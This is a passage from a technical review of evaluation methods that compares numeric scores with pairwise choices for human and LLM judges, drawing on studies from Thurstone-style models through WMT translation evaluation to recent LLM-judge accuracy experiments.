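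The simplest version of the law, Case V, assumes zero correlation and equal spreads. The distance between two answers is then 1.41 · x₁₂ spreads, so an answer that wins 76% of comparisons is one spread better. The method works only if the judgments are somewhat inconsistent. If one answer wins every time, we can infer that it is far ahead, but not how far. The scale also has an arbitrary zero and unit, like a scale of scores. With logistic noise in place of the bell curve, Case V becomes the Bradley–Terry model.

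### When does lower noise make up for lost detail?

In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) argue that people don't compare two things by first scoring each one. A direct choice may therefore be more useful than two scores, even though a score can take many values and a choice only two. If people did choose by working out which score was higher, the choice couldn't add any information to the scores. This follows from the data processing inequality, a result in information theory that processing data can't add information about the thing measured.

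Researchers tested this with seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. Each task had 100 participants, randomly assigned either to estimate numbers or to choose which of two items had the larger number. The researchers then converted each person's estimates into choices. On each of five tasks with known answers, direct choices were wrong less often. For distances between American cities, 17% of direct choices were wrong, compared with 46% of the choices derived from estimates. The researchers compared each person's estimates only with one another, so some people guessing consistently higher than others can't explain the difference.

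People also finished the comparison version faster on all seven tasks, partly because each pair of items required one reply instead of two. Comparing circles took 98 seconds and estimating their areas took 181, so the time per reply was about the same.

To find out when lower noise is worth the lost detail, Shah and colleagues assume that a score equals true quality plus noise with variance σ_c², and that a choice depends on the true difference plus noise with variance σ_o². Someone has a budget of n judgments for d items, divided equally among the items or among all possible pairs. With the best method for each form, the average squared error per item in the worst case is

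scores: dσ_c²/n

choices: between 0.0008κ · dσ_o²/n and (5/κ²) · dσ_o²/n

The factor κ depends on how widely the items' quality can vary relative to the noise, and is never more than 0.25. Both errors contain d/n, which cancels when they are compared, so which form is better depends on the noise levels and the range of quality, not on the number of items or judgments.

The theorem is much less useful as a practical test. Even with κ at its maximum, it guarantees that choices are better only if σ_c² is more than 80 times σ_o², and that scores are better only if σ_c² is less than 0.0002 times σ_o². Almost all real cases fall between these limits. The theorem also assumes a large number of judgments, independent bell-curve noise, and a known range of quality and noise level for the choices. It includes no offsets or slopes, so it supports comparisons only because they may be less noisy. It doesn't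 address whether scales are arbitrary.

When two answers are nearly equal in quality and both methods are equally noisy, 100 direct choices carry about as much information about the quality gap as 64 pairs of scores. One choice is therefore more informative than one pair of scores if choosing directly cuts the typical noise in the perceived difference by more than about 20%. Scoring two answers separately takes two LLM calls, so choices give more information per call even without that reduction. If the researcher wants only one verdict on one pair, any reduction in noise is enough to make a direct choice better, because the size of the difference between the scores wouldn't be used anyway.

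Shah and colleagues checked their prediction on three of the tasks. They repeatedly drew five people from each group, estimated the true values from their replies, and rescaled the results to run from −1 to 1.

| Task | Wrong choices, asked directly | Wrong choices, from numbers | Squared error from choices | Squared error from numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 0.358 | 0.350 |
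| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 0.168 | 0.330 |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 0.444 | 0.508 |

Choices did best where they reduced mistakes most. The paper counts spelling as a win for numbers, but the difference was only 0.008, while the standard deviation between draws was more than 0.1. Choices also produced the more accurate order on all three tasks. It is therefore worth trying both forms on a few items with known answers and measuring the noise before choosing one.

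In the longer paper that followed, *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), the judge can also report the size of the difference as a number. When all pairs are compared equally often, the error shrinks at the same rate as with direct choices, so the extra information improves the estimate only by a constant factor, though that factor can be large. The labellers in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) put a money value on their preferences, which took them roughly 6–10% longer. Training on those values gave a squared error 56% lower than training on the choices alone. Squared error depends on estimating the size of a preference correctly, where choices are weakest, so this result doesn't show that training on the values identified the better answer more often. Money values also bring back the slope problem, since one person may pay ten times as much as another for the same improvement.

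### Can scores from different judges be compared at all?

Even when judges' scales are completely unknown, their scores can hold useful information beyond the order of each judge's own scores. Wang and Shah (2018) prove this in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, contrary to what researchers often assume. They drop the offset and slope and let each judge turn quality into a score by any rule that always gives better items higher scores.

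In their basic case, two judges each score one of two items, assigned at random. Neither judge has ranked anything, so a method that uses only rankings has to guess and is right half the time. Picking the item with the higher score is no safer. In the example at the start of this section, the lenient judge always gives the higher score, so this rule is right only when the lenient judge gets B. Wang and Shah show that no fixed rule beats guessing in every case.

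A rule with some randomness does. It picks the item with the higher score with probability

(1 + w(g)) / 2

Here g is the gap between the scores, and w is any function that rises with the gap, starting at 0 or above and always staying below 1, such as w(g) = g/(1 + g). A small gap makes the rule close to a coin toss, and a large one makes it favour the higher score strongly. These are the results for the strict and lenient judges:

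| Assignment | Scores | Gap | Chance of picking the higher score | Chance of picking B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict judge gets B | A 8, B 7 | 1 | 75% | 25% |
| Strict judge gets A | A 6, B 9 | 3 | 87.5% | 87.5% |

The two assignments are equally likely, so the rule picks the better answer 56.25% of the time. It works because the gap between the scores is larger when the higher-scoring answer is better. The differences in leniency and quality partly cancel in the first row and add up in the second.

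This holds for any two judges. If we add B's score minus A's score under the two assignments, the sum equals the strict judge's gap between B and A plus the lenient judge's gap. Both gaps are positive because B is better, so if one assignment gives A the higher score, the other must give B the higher score by a larger margin. Thomas Cover used a similar idea for a version of the two-envelope problem, in which someone sees one of two unknown numbers and has to guess whether it is the larger. Comparing the number they see with a random number gives them a better than even chance of guessing correctly.

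With more judges, each still scoring one item, choosing the item with the higher average or median score is not guaranteed to beat a guess either. A method that is guaranteed to do so pairs the judges, applies the random rule to each pair and takes a majority vote. Wang and Shah also extend the method to longer rankings, where it uses scores to order neighbouring items that the judges' rankings leave undecided.

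The guarantee comes with a loss of accuracy if the judges were already reliable. In a simulation with perfectly calibrated judges, picking the higher score was always right, while the random rule was right only about 62% of the time, and about 55% when one judge added a point to every score. The proof also needs random assignment. If the lenient judge always scored the same model's answers, the gap between the scores would not be evidence of quality. The proof also assumes a continuous scale on which different qualities never get the same score, as Villemaud and colleagues note when they contrast it with their own result on rounding.

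The proof shows that scores from unfamiliar judges carry information beyond their order, but it doesn't show that scores are better than direct choices. In the two-item case, the alternative to using the scores is a coin toss, because neither judge saw both items. Under the same noise-free assumptions, a single judge who compared both items would always choose correctly.

### Why two levels can be safer than three

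A single judge's scores can still mislead when they are averaged over many questions to rank models. Even if the judge always gives better answers higher scores, an uneven scale can put the averages in the wrong order. Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Judging LLMs*, ask when an LLM judge's scores can reveal the true ranking of models without any correct scores to check against. They assume unlimited data to rule out sampling error.

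A judge can be described by how often it gives each score to answers that truly deserve a 1, a 2 and so on. The main assumption, called constancy, is that these rates are the same for every model. With two levels, such as right and wrong, constancy is enough to rank models correctly if the judge is better than chance. Suppose a judge accepts 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. A model with 60% right answers gets a pass rate of 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 30% = 60%, and a model with 50% right answers gets 55%. The second rate is too high, but a model with more right answers always gets a higher pass rate, so the order is correct even if nobody knows the judge's error rates.

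With three levels this can fail. Suppose the judge gives these scores to 100 answers from each of two models:

| | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 | 80 | 10 | 2.0 |
| Model B | 30 | 30 | 40 | 2.1 |

If the judge makes no mistakes, B is better. But the judge might give a 2 to half of the answers that deserve a 1, and score everything else correctly. Then the true number of 1s is twice the number in the table, and the extra ones come out of the 2s:

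| | Deserves 1 | Deserves 2 | Deserves 3 | True average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20 | 70 | 10 | 1.9 |
| Model B | 60 | 0 | 40 | 1.8 |

In this case, A is better. Both explanations fit the judge's scores exactly, and in each the judge treats both models alike, so more scores from the same judge would never settle the question. Settling it requires some knowledge of the judge's mistakes, for instance from a sample of answers that people have marked.

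Vossler and colleagues see this as support for the folk wisdom that LLM judges do better with two levels. However, the theorem concerns which rankings the data can determine, and a pass-or-fail score discards differences that someone may care about. Direct choices also have two outcomes, but the theorem doesn't cover them because a model's win rate also depends on its opponents.

The danger also varies by dataset. The team relaxed the constancy assumption step by step on five benchmarks and checked whether the estimated rankings changed. On MT-Bench, GPQA (a science test) and a set of news summaries, the correlation between the new and original rankings stayed above 0.95. On Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems marked on three levels, it fell to 0.86, partly because the models were so close together. It fell furthest, to 0.77, on MMLU-Pro, where answers are marked right or wrong. Using only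 two levels protects a ranking from an uneven scale, but not from a judge that is more lenient towards some models than others.

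## Do people judge more consistently when they compare than when they score?

People are usually more consistent when they compare than when they score, but the gain is sometimes tiny and depends on what they are judging. Researchers test consistency by asking one person to judge the same item twice or by checking whether different people agree, but neither test shows that a judgment is right.

People often give the same item a different score the second time. In *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) had online workers rate 3,207 English words and short phrases from −4 (most negative) to 4 (most positive). When workers rated a term again, between a few minutes and a few days later, they gave a different number 37% of the time. The average change was 1.27 points.

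Workers also judged the same terms by best–worst scaling, a method related to direct choice. They saw four terms at a time and picked the most positive and the most negative, which orders five of the six possible pairs. A term's final score is the share of times workers picked it as most positive minus the share of times they picked it as most negative.

Kiritchenko and Mohammad had about 64,000 replies for each method. They split each method's replies at random into halves and compared the rankings from the two halves. The correlation was 0.98 for best–worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings. Best–worst scaling needed only 30% as many replies to reach 0.95. But each best–worst reply involves reading four terms and picking two, and the study didn't measure the effort. If a best–worst reply takes more than about 3.3 times as long as a rating, best–worst scaling saves no time.

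The difference was much larger on 83 positive phrases that contain a negation, such as "nothing wrong", where the correlation was 0.79 for best–worst scaling and 0.17 for ratings. These phrases probably differ little in how positive they are, so small errors can easily change their ranking, but this affects both methods.

### Clarity and fluency

Results for whole texts were more mixed. Belz and Kow (2010), in *Comparing Rating Scales and Preference Judgements in Language Evaluation*, ran three pairs of experiments on computer-generated text. In one experiment of each pair, people scored texts one at a time. In the other, they saw two texts and moved a slider towards the better one, moving it further if their preference was stronger. The slider records a graded preference, so the experiments don't test direct choices.

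The table gives Kendall's W, a measure of how closely judges agree on a ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement. The second criterion had slightly different names in the three experiments, but it always meant how well the text reads.

| Texts | Clarity, scores | Clarity, preferences | Fluency, scores | Fluency, preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| References to people in Wikipedia articles | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
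| Weather forecasts | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Descriptions of furniture and faces | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.65 |

Agreement about clarity rose every time, while agreement about fluency barely changed. Self-consistency, which the team could compare only for the Wikipedia texts, rose from 0.53 to 0.69 for clarity and fell from 0.72 to 0.71 for fluency. According to the paper's abstract, preferences are more consistent in general, but nearly all of the improvement is in clarity. People may already have a good standard for fluent English, whereas they can see from a second text how much clearer a reference could have been.

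Preferences also revealed more statistically significant differences between systems than scores did for the clarity of weather forecasts (34 against 24, out of a possible 55). However, the preference version had 1,210 trials and the scoring version 484, and more data alone would reveal more differences. The Wikipedia experiments are a fairer test because each version had ten judges and 300 trials. In those experiments, preferences revealed more differences than scores for clarity (26 against 19, out of a possible 45) but fewer for fluency (24 against 27).

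### Translators who see two versions

Professional translators might have steadier standards than online workers. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) had the same three translators judge each passage in three ways: marking the errors in one translation at a time, marking the errors in two translations side by side, and giving a preference on a five-level scale without marking errors. In the first two set-ups, the number and severity of the errors determined the score. The analysis covered 220 Chinese-to-English passages and 104 English-to-German ones.

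The team reduced every result to a win, a loss or a tie and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha.

| | Errors, one translation | Errors, side by side | Graded preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, Chinese to English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Agreement, English to German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Ties, Chinese to English | 7% | 17% | 19% |
| Ties, English to German | 7% | 12% | 16% |

Graded preferences were barely more consistent than separate scores, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that neither side-by-side method significantly improved these experts' agreement. The main advantage of graded preferences is their lower cost, which the researchers estimate is about a third less than that of marking errors one translation at a time. All three methods favoured the same system in nine of the ten pairs of translation systems.

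Seeing both translations made translators more consistent. When the same error appeared in both, Chinese–English translators marked it consistently 27% of the time if they worked on one translation at a time, and 68% of the time if they saw the two side by side. For English–German, the figures were 45% and 79%. This helps to explain the ties, because a translator who marks a shared error in only one of two equally good translations makes the other look better.

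Consistency also improved between translations that never appeared together, from 27% to 47% for Chinese to English. Comparing may have helped the translators apply their standards more consistently. They may also have improved with practice, since the team collected the one-at-a-time judgments in 2023 and the comparative ones in 2024.

People can also score answers jointly, with several on one screen. Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Contrastive ESA* with professional translators and ten sets of English–Japanese translations, nine by machines and one by a person. The translators marked errors and then scored each translation from 0 to 100. Disagreement in the table is the average difference between two scores for the same translation.

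| Translations on screen | Seconds per passage | Disagreement between translators | Disagreement with oneself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 | 20.0 | 9.7 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 19.0 | 14.1 |
| 3 | 53.7 | 17.0 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 59.3 | 19.0 | 8.4 |

Zouhar and colleagues recommend showing three translations at once, which saved 31% of the time and gave the best agreement between translators. Translators' self-consistency didn't improve with three and was worst with two. The better agreement may also be partly due to a narrower range of scores, because translators' scores differ by less when all the scores are closer together. The average scores of the best and worst systems were 22.4 points apart with one translation on screen and 18.7 points apart with three. Translators also marked fewer errors with three, 1.5 per passage instead of 1.9, which accounts for part of the time saved.

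The other translations on the screen had little effect on a translation's score. Showing a stronger one alongside it lowered the score by about half a point on average. Mixing scores from different layouts is a bigger risk, because the weakest system averaged 58.0 when it appeared alone and 68.7 when it appeared with one other system.

Better instructions helped about as much as showing a translation alongside others. In a smaller test with one translation on screen, a tutorial, clearer guidelines and written descriptions of the score bands cut disagreement between translators from 15.9 points to 13.4.

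### Why the translation contest went back to scores

The organisers of the main annual machine translation contest, now called the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), have switched between scoring and ranking more than once. In 2006, as Song and colleagues recount, judges rated fluency and accuracy on five-point scales. In 2007 the organisers had judges rank five translations instead, because judges agreed with each other more when ranking. In 2016 they tried direct assessment, in which judges score each translation separately from 0 to 100, and in 2017 it replaced ranking as the official method.

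Ranking had drawbacks that agreement figures don't measure. The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of systems, so a large contest has to sample pairs and use a statistical model to estimate the rest. A ranking also can't show whether the best system is good, or whether this year's systems are better than last year's. Scores can show both, at least if the standard stays fixed. In the 2016 trial, direct assessment put the systems in much the same order as ranking did, so the organisers lost little by switching.

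The organisers dealt with strict and lenient judges by rescaling each person's scores to a common average and spread, which removes the offsets and slopes described in the previous section. They dealt with noise by collecting more scores. According to Song and colleagues, direct assessment is reliable when each item gets 15 or more scores. The switch therefore shows that averages over many noisy scores were good enough for ranking systems, and that the organisers wanted something a ranking couldn't give them. It isn't evidence that people score as consistently as they compare.

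As translation systems improved, judges using direct assessment mistakenly rated very good human translations below machine output. In 2021 the contest introduced error marking by experts who could see the surrounding text. This changed the judges, the task and the context at the same time, so we can't conclude that the 0–100 scale caused the earlier mistakes.

### Scores with the alternatives in view

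Novikova, Dušek and Rieser (2018), in *RankME*, tried to combine the detail of scores with the consistency of comparisons. They used magnitude estimation, in which a reference text has a fixed score and the judge gives double that score to a text that seems twice as good. In their new method, RankME, judges used this scale on the outputs of several systems side by side. Three online workers judged each of 300 short texts from three systems. Agreement was measured by intra-class correlation, where 1 is perfect.

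| Method | Naturalness | Overall quality | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-point scale, one text | 0.12 | 0.41 | 0.78 |
| Magnitude estimation, one text | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| RankME, side by side | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.82 |

For overall quality, changing the scale improved consistency more (0.41 to 0.60) than showing the texts together did (0.60 to 0.68). For naturalness, the two steps helped equally.

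These figures come from separate tasks for each criterion. When workers judged all three criteria in one task, RankME's agreement on overall quality was only 0.10, and the ordinary six-point scale did best on informativeness, at 0.93. Asking one question at a time therefore affected agreement on overall quality more than either the scale or the side-by-side view did. *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019) describes a later contest with 20 systems and a baseline that used RankME for human evaluation and showed workers five outputs at a time.

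### Chatbots with different weaknesses

A method can suit one pair of models and fail on another. For *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022) compared BlenderBot3B, an early chatbot, with three relatives. One had no minimum reply length, one was much smaller, and one had no extra training on conversations. Online workers used five methods, and these are BlenderBot3B's win rates when the question was whom they would prefer to talk to:

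| Method | Against shorter replies | Against the smaller model | Against the model without conversation training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between two replies at every turn | 74% | 49% | 93% |
| Choose between two whole conversations | 77% | 56% | 70% |
| The same, but each chatbot talks to itself | 82% | 55% | 66% |
| Mark each reply of one chatbot | 55% | 59% | 64% |
| Score one whole conversation from 1 to 5 | 58% | 60% | 71% |

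For the two scoring methods, the team calculated how often a randomly drawn rating of BlenderBot3B would beat a randomly drawn rating of the other model. Choosing between replies at every turn showed that the model without conversation training was weaker, perhaps because people easily notice a nonsensical reply in the middle of a chat. The same method showed no difference between the larger and smaller models. Scoring whole conversations worked best for telling those two apart.

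Smith and colleagues expected BlenderBot3B to be better and treated a higher win rate for it as a sign of a more sensitive method. That is reasonable when the models differ in conversation training, but less reasonable when they differ in length. Differences in length are easy to see when two conversations are side by side. If length is irrelevant to the criterion, a higher win rate could just mean that the comparison made length more noticeable.

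Scores of single chatbots also depended heavily on the day the team collected them, perhaps because different workers were online. The team therefore had workers rate all four chatbots over the same period, so that any shift in standards affected every chatbot equally. Scores of whole conversations still varied most when the team repeated the analysis on separate batches of data. But scoring took 4.4 hours of work per chatbot and covered three questions at once, while choosing took about 6 hours per pair of chatbots for each question.

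### Essays in schools

Comparative judgment has been tested in practice for longest in education. In the 1990s the assessment researcher Alastair Pollitt introduced it to British exam boards to check whether different boards' A-level exams were equally demanding. Judges compared students' work from two boards directly, whereas before they had to compare one board's work with their idea of the other board's standard.

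Pollitt later developed an adaptive version for marking. Teachers or examiners repeatedly choose the better of two pieces of work, and after each round, software estimates every piece's quality with a version of the Bradley–Terry model. The next round pairs pieces with similar estimates, because those comparisons are more informative. A comparison that either piece is equally likely to win provides 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 units of Fisher information, while one that the better piece wins 90% of the time provides only 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.

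In a 2009 trial, 54 judges assessed 1,000 pieces of writing by primary school pupils. After 16 judgments of each piece, or about 8,000 comparisons, the reported reliability was 0.96. Later work reported a reliability of 0.93 after about nine judgments of each piece, supposedly for no more than the cost of having one person mark each piece. Since nine judgments mean nine readings, the claim about cost can be true only if judges decide very quickly.

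The reliability figures themselves are in dispute. The usual formula is

reliability = 1 − (error variance / variance of the estimated scores)

If the error variance is 0.4 and the estimated scores have a variance of 2, reliability is 0.80. If something increases the variance of the scores to 4 while the error variance stays at 0.4, reliability rises to 0.90, although the judges are no better. Assessment researchers Tom Bramley and Sylvia Vitello argue that adaptive pairing increases the variance of the scores in this way.

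Suppose, as an extreme case, that all the essays are equally good and the judges toss coins. In the second round, adaptive pairing matches first-round winners with each other. An essay that wins again gets credit for beating a strong opponent, though both were just lucky, and it is seldom compared with first-round losers, which might correct the mistake. The estimates spread out, and the formula treats the extra spread as real differences in quality. Pollitt has responded with his own simulations, and the size of the inflation is still unsettled.

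The argument is about how the pairs are chosen, not about comparison itself. A reliability of 0.96 from an adaptive system is not comparable with 0.96 from ordinary marking. Choosing pairs at random avoids the problem, and so does correlating the results of two separate groups of judges, each with its own pairings. Kiritchenko and Mohammad did something close to this with their halves.

### People who judge language models

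In *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, Popp, Keck and colleagues had 20 people judge eight texts by four LLMs, with five people using each method. Rating the texts on five-point scales took 26 minutes on average, answering yes-or-no questions about each text took 33, best–worst scaling took 38, and choosing between all possible pairs took 61. GPT-4 came first overall and Mistral-7B last with every method, but the two models in between changed places. Luminous-Base, a German model, was second with pairwise choices, and Llama-2-70B was second with best–worst scaling.

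The choices took longest because there were so many of them. Eight texts make 28 pairs, so judging them on ten criteria took 280 choices, at about 13 seconds each. The 80 ratings took about 20 seconds each. Three of the five people who compared pairs found the work tedious, and some began to skim the texts. A method that is more consistent for a few comparisons may therefore become less consistent over hundreds.

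Popp and colleagues call the five-point ratings the most cost-effective method. They estimate that comparing the eight texts properly would take 13 people using ratings and 153 to 187 using the other methods. But the study had only five people per method, far too few to support such a large difference. It also didn't measure whether anyone's judgments were repeatable.

People who set up an LLM judge have different needs from people who read the answers. Ashktorab and colleagues had 15 practitioners at IBM write criteria for an LLM judge on three tasks, once for scoring and once for pairwise comparison. The practitioners preferred scoring when they wanted clarity and control over individual verdicts, and comparison when the criterion was subjective or hard to define. They rated the judge's explanations 0.73 points more helpful with scoring, on a five-point scale, but their trust in the judge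 didn't differ significantly between the two methods.

The practitioners tested their criteria more often with scoring, which could mean that a rubric encourages people to refine it or that it requires more refinement. Their preferences also don't show which form gave more consistent verdicts. Some of their disagreements came from having different criteria, and would have arisen whether they scored or compared. When judging whether an office party invitation was inclusive, some practitioners wanted it to name every culture's holidays, others wanted it to name none, and one wanted a $40 limit on gifts.

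## Which form do LLM judges handle best?

Direct choice is usually the most accurate form for a strong LLM judge. Its lead shrinks, and sometimes disappears, when the researcher averages the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one, instead of taking the most likely score. Small judges often do better with scores than with choices. Nearly all the accuracy tests used judges released in 2025 or earlier, so the direction of the results is more useful than the exact margins.

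### Early tests favoured comparison

In 2023, comparison looked like the clear winner. Liusie, Manakul and Gales (2023), in *LLM Comparative Assessment*, had small open models judge 16 machine-written summaries of each of 100 texts. In one version, the judge scored each summary from 1 to 10. In another, it chose the better summary in every possible pair, in both orders, and a summary's share of wins decided its rank. A third version used G-Eval's averaged scores and more detailed instructions. These are the rank correlations with human ratings of coherence:

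| Judge | Plain scores | G-Eval | Direct choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlanT5-3B | 0.145 | 0.105 | 0.512 |
| FlanT5-11B | 0.007 | 0.192 | 0.442 |
| Llama-2-chat-7B | 0.086 | 0.282 | 0.279 |
| Llama-2-chat-13B | 0.099 | 0.532 | 0.409 |

Plain scores were almost useless, but the test put them at a disadvantage. Each score was a single random draw at temperature 1, while the team read the choices directly from the judge's probabilities. Across the four qualities studied, G-Eval beat direct choices in four of the eight results for the Llama models, but in none of the eight for these FlanT5 models.

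Direct choices also took 240 comparisons per text, whereas scoring took 16 judgments. Making all the comparisons improved accuracy only slightly. FlanT5-3B ordered 68% of pairs correctly for coherence when it compared only the two summaries in question, and 71% when it compared all 16. Scores worked better than choices when FlanT5-3B judged whether sentences matched the data behind them. Its correlation with human judgments was 0.385 with scores and 0.128 with choices.

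Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning with Human Judgement*, found a similar advantage with a stronger judge. Their method, PairS, sorts texts by comparing them and keeps several possible orders when the judge is unsure. With GPT-4-turbo, the correlation with human ratings of coherence rose from 0.55 to 0.64 on one set of news summaries, from 0.44 to 0.53 on another, and from 0.35 to 0.44 on short stories. G-Eval hardly improved on plain scores with this judge.

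Two of the other judges, GPT-3.5-turbo and Mistral-7B, did worse with comparisons when judging the factual consistency of summaries. People had given 87% of those summaries full marks, so most pairs had no real difference in consistency.

Liu and colleagues also checked whether scores failed only because judges overuse certain numbers. They adjusted the judge's scores so that each number came up about as often as it did in human ratings. This reduced the average error from 1.62 points to 1.16 on stories but increased it from 0.78 to 0.86 on summaries, so the overuse of certain numbers can't be the whole explanation.

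### Three forms on the same pairs

Wang and colleagues tested separate scoring, joint scoring and direct choice on the same pairs of answers. Each form used two calls per pair. Separate scoring used one call for each answer, and the other two forms used one for each order of the answers. The judges were GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Prometheus-2-7B, a small open model trained for judging.

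They used RewardBench and the 1,132 MT-Bench comparisons on which all the human judges agreed. The table gives accuracy when the researchers averaged over the judge's probabilities. "Explained" means the judge wrote a short explanation before its verdict.

| Judge and form | RewardBench | RewardBench, explained | MT-Bench | MT-Bench, explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, separate scores | 88.0% | 87.4% | 83.2% | 83.6% |
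| GPT-4o, joint scores | 87.6% | 87.1% | 86.8% | 86.3% |
| GPT-4o, direct choice | 90.5% | 88.6% | 85.9% | 87.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, separate scores | 79.3% | 72.7% | 81.5% | 78.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, joint scores | 76.8% | 72.1% | 81.2% | 82.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, direct choice | 68.6% | 74.2% | 76.5% | 80.0% |
| Mistral-7B, separate scores | 72.1% | 63.8% | 74.0% | 62.6% |
| Mistral-7B, joint scores | 71.0% | 68.1% | 80.4% | 80.0% |
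| Mistral-7B, direct choice | 59.1% | 63.9% | 65.5% | 73.5% |
| Prometheus-2-7B, separate scores | 75.2% | 64.6% | 81.6% | 72.1% |
| Prometheus-2-7B, joint scores | 70.8% | 70.5% | 80.9% | 78.3% |
| Prometheus-2-7B, direct choice | 48.8% | 69.7% | 33.4% | 75.4% |

GPT-4o got its best result on each benchmark by choosing directly between the two answers. The three small judges did best on both benchmarks when they scored the answers, either separately or together. Wang and colleagues suggest that only a fairly capable model can make good use of a second answer in the prompt.

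Joint scoring was meant to test whether GPT-4o gains from seeing both answers or from not having to give numbers, but the two benchmarks gave opposite results. On RewardBench without explanations, seeing both answers made no difference overall (88.0% to 87.6%), while dropping the numbers helped (87.6% to 90.5%). On MT-Bench, seeing both answers helped (83.2% to 86.8%), but dropping the numbers did not (86.8% to 85.9%, a gap small enough to be chance).

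The RewardBench total averages over two large effects. On reasoning questions, GPT-4o's accuracy was 88.0% with separate scores, 92.4% with joint scores and 93.6% with direct choices, so most of the gain came from seeing both answers. On the difficult chat questions, the figures were 79.8%, 70.8% and 79.4%. Scoring the two answers together lowered accuracy by nine points, while direct choices were about as accurate as separate scores. Whether it matters more to show the judge both answers or to ask for a choice instead of scores therefore depends on the questions.

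### Much of the lead depends on how the researcher reads the score

The figures above use averaging, the method most favorable to scores. If the researchers had instead taken GPT-4o's most likely score for each answer, separate scoring on RewardBench would have been right 84.0% of the time, not 88.0%. Direct choices without averaging were right 89.7% of the time, so averaging reduced the lead of direct choice from 5.7 points to 2.5.

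The small judges gained even more from averaging. With separate scores, it raised accuracy from 72.2% to 79.3% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 62.7% to 72.1% for Mistral-7B and from 66.0% to 75.2% for Prometheus-2-7B. Across all judges, forms and question types, averaging did better than using the most likely reply in 92 of 120 cases. It helps with separate scores mainly because it breaks ties.

Wang and colleagues also tried a more cautious reading, which lowers an answer's average according to how much probability the judge gives to scores below it:

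cautious score = average − √(Σ p(k) · (average − k)²), adding up only the scores k below the average

In the earlier Moon example, answer A averaged 7.9 and answer B averaged 7.4. B loses more under cautious scoring because its probabilities included a 20% chance of a 6. The cautious scores are about 7.5 for A and 6.7 for B, which widens the gap from 0.5 to about 0.8. On RewardBench, cautious scoring raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 88.0% to 88.4% and Llama-3.1-8B's from 79.3% to 79.9%. The gain is small, but it needs no extra model calls once the probabilities are available.

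### When a written explanation helps

Asking judges for an explanation usually made their scores less accurate. When the four judges scored answers separately on RewardBench, leaving out the explanation raised accuracy by an average of 6.5 points if the researchers averaged the possible scores, weighted by probability, but by only 1.4 points if they took the most likely score. As described earlier, an explanation leaves less information in the probabilities.

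When small judges made direct choices, giving an explanation helped more than the resulting loss of information hurt. Prometheus-2-7B chose the right MT-Bench answer 75.4% of the time with an explanation, but only 33.4% of the time without one, well below chance. Joint scoring was much less sensitive to whether the judge gave an explanation, perhaps because scoring each answer is itself a short step of reasoning before the verdict.

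Explanations lowered GPT-4o's accuracy with direct choices on RewardBench but slightly raised it on MT-Bench. Wang and colleagues tried only one explanation prompt per form, and none of the four judges was a model built for long reasoning. The results are a reason to test a judge with and without explanations, but not to switch off reasoning in current models.

### Asking how much better

A graded preference requires more information from the judge, and seems to make an 8-billion-parameter judge less accurate. Wang and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B two options (A or B), three (with a tie) or five (with "significantly" and "slightly" better). The table shows how often it favoured the right answer, regardless of how strong a preference it reported.

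| Options | RewardBench | RewardBench, explained | MT-Bench | MT-Bench, explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 68.6% | 74.2% | 76.5% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 66.3% | 73.2% | 70.8% | 78.1% |
| 5 | 58.5% | 70.0% | 64.8% | 77.1% |

Two options did best in every column, and Wang and colleagues conclude that this format works best overall. Using five options lowered accuracy by 3 to 4 points with an explanation and by 10 to 12 without one. Arena-Hard and WildBench use five, but they rank whole models over many questions, so losing some accuracy on single pairs may not matter.

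The tie option lowered accuracy more when the researchers used only the judge's stated verdicts. With explanations and two options, Llama-3.1-8B was right on 68.9% of RewardBench pairs. Adding the tie option reduced this to 56.7%, because the judge declared ties or changed its verdict when the answers swapped places. Averaging its probabilities over both orders before reading the verdict raised accuracy to 73.1%.

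### Why more questions may not fix unreliable scores

A form should be accurate on single pairs, but when someone compares two models over a whole benchmark, different judges also need to reach the same conclusion. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) measured this agreement with about 350,000 judgments of 42 systems, each a model with a particular set of instructions. Nine judges, including Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, both released in 2026, scored single answers from 0 to 5 with one general rubric.

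Every judge scored every answer three times. The first attempt failed because the service that passed on the requests returned saved copies of earlier replies 99.8% of the time. If this had gone unnoticed, it would have seemed that LLM judges almost always give the same answer the same score.

Anand splits the variation in scores into parts. Some systems are better than others, and this variation, V_s, is what a benchmark is meant to measure. A judge's overall leniency cancels out when it scores every system. Four sources of error remain:

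error variance = V_sq/n_q + V_sj/n_j + V_sqj/(n_q·n_j) + V_e/(n_q·n_j·n_r)

Here n_q is the number of questions, n_j the number of judges and n_r the number of repeats. V_sq is large if different questions suit different systems. V_sj is large if different judges favour different systems. V_sqj covers combinations of the two, and V_e is random variation between repeats. Reliability is the share of the variation in the final averages that comes from real differences between systems:

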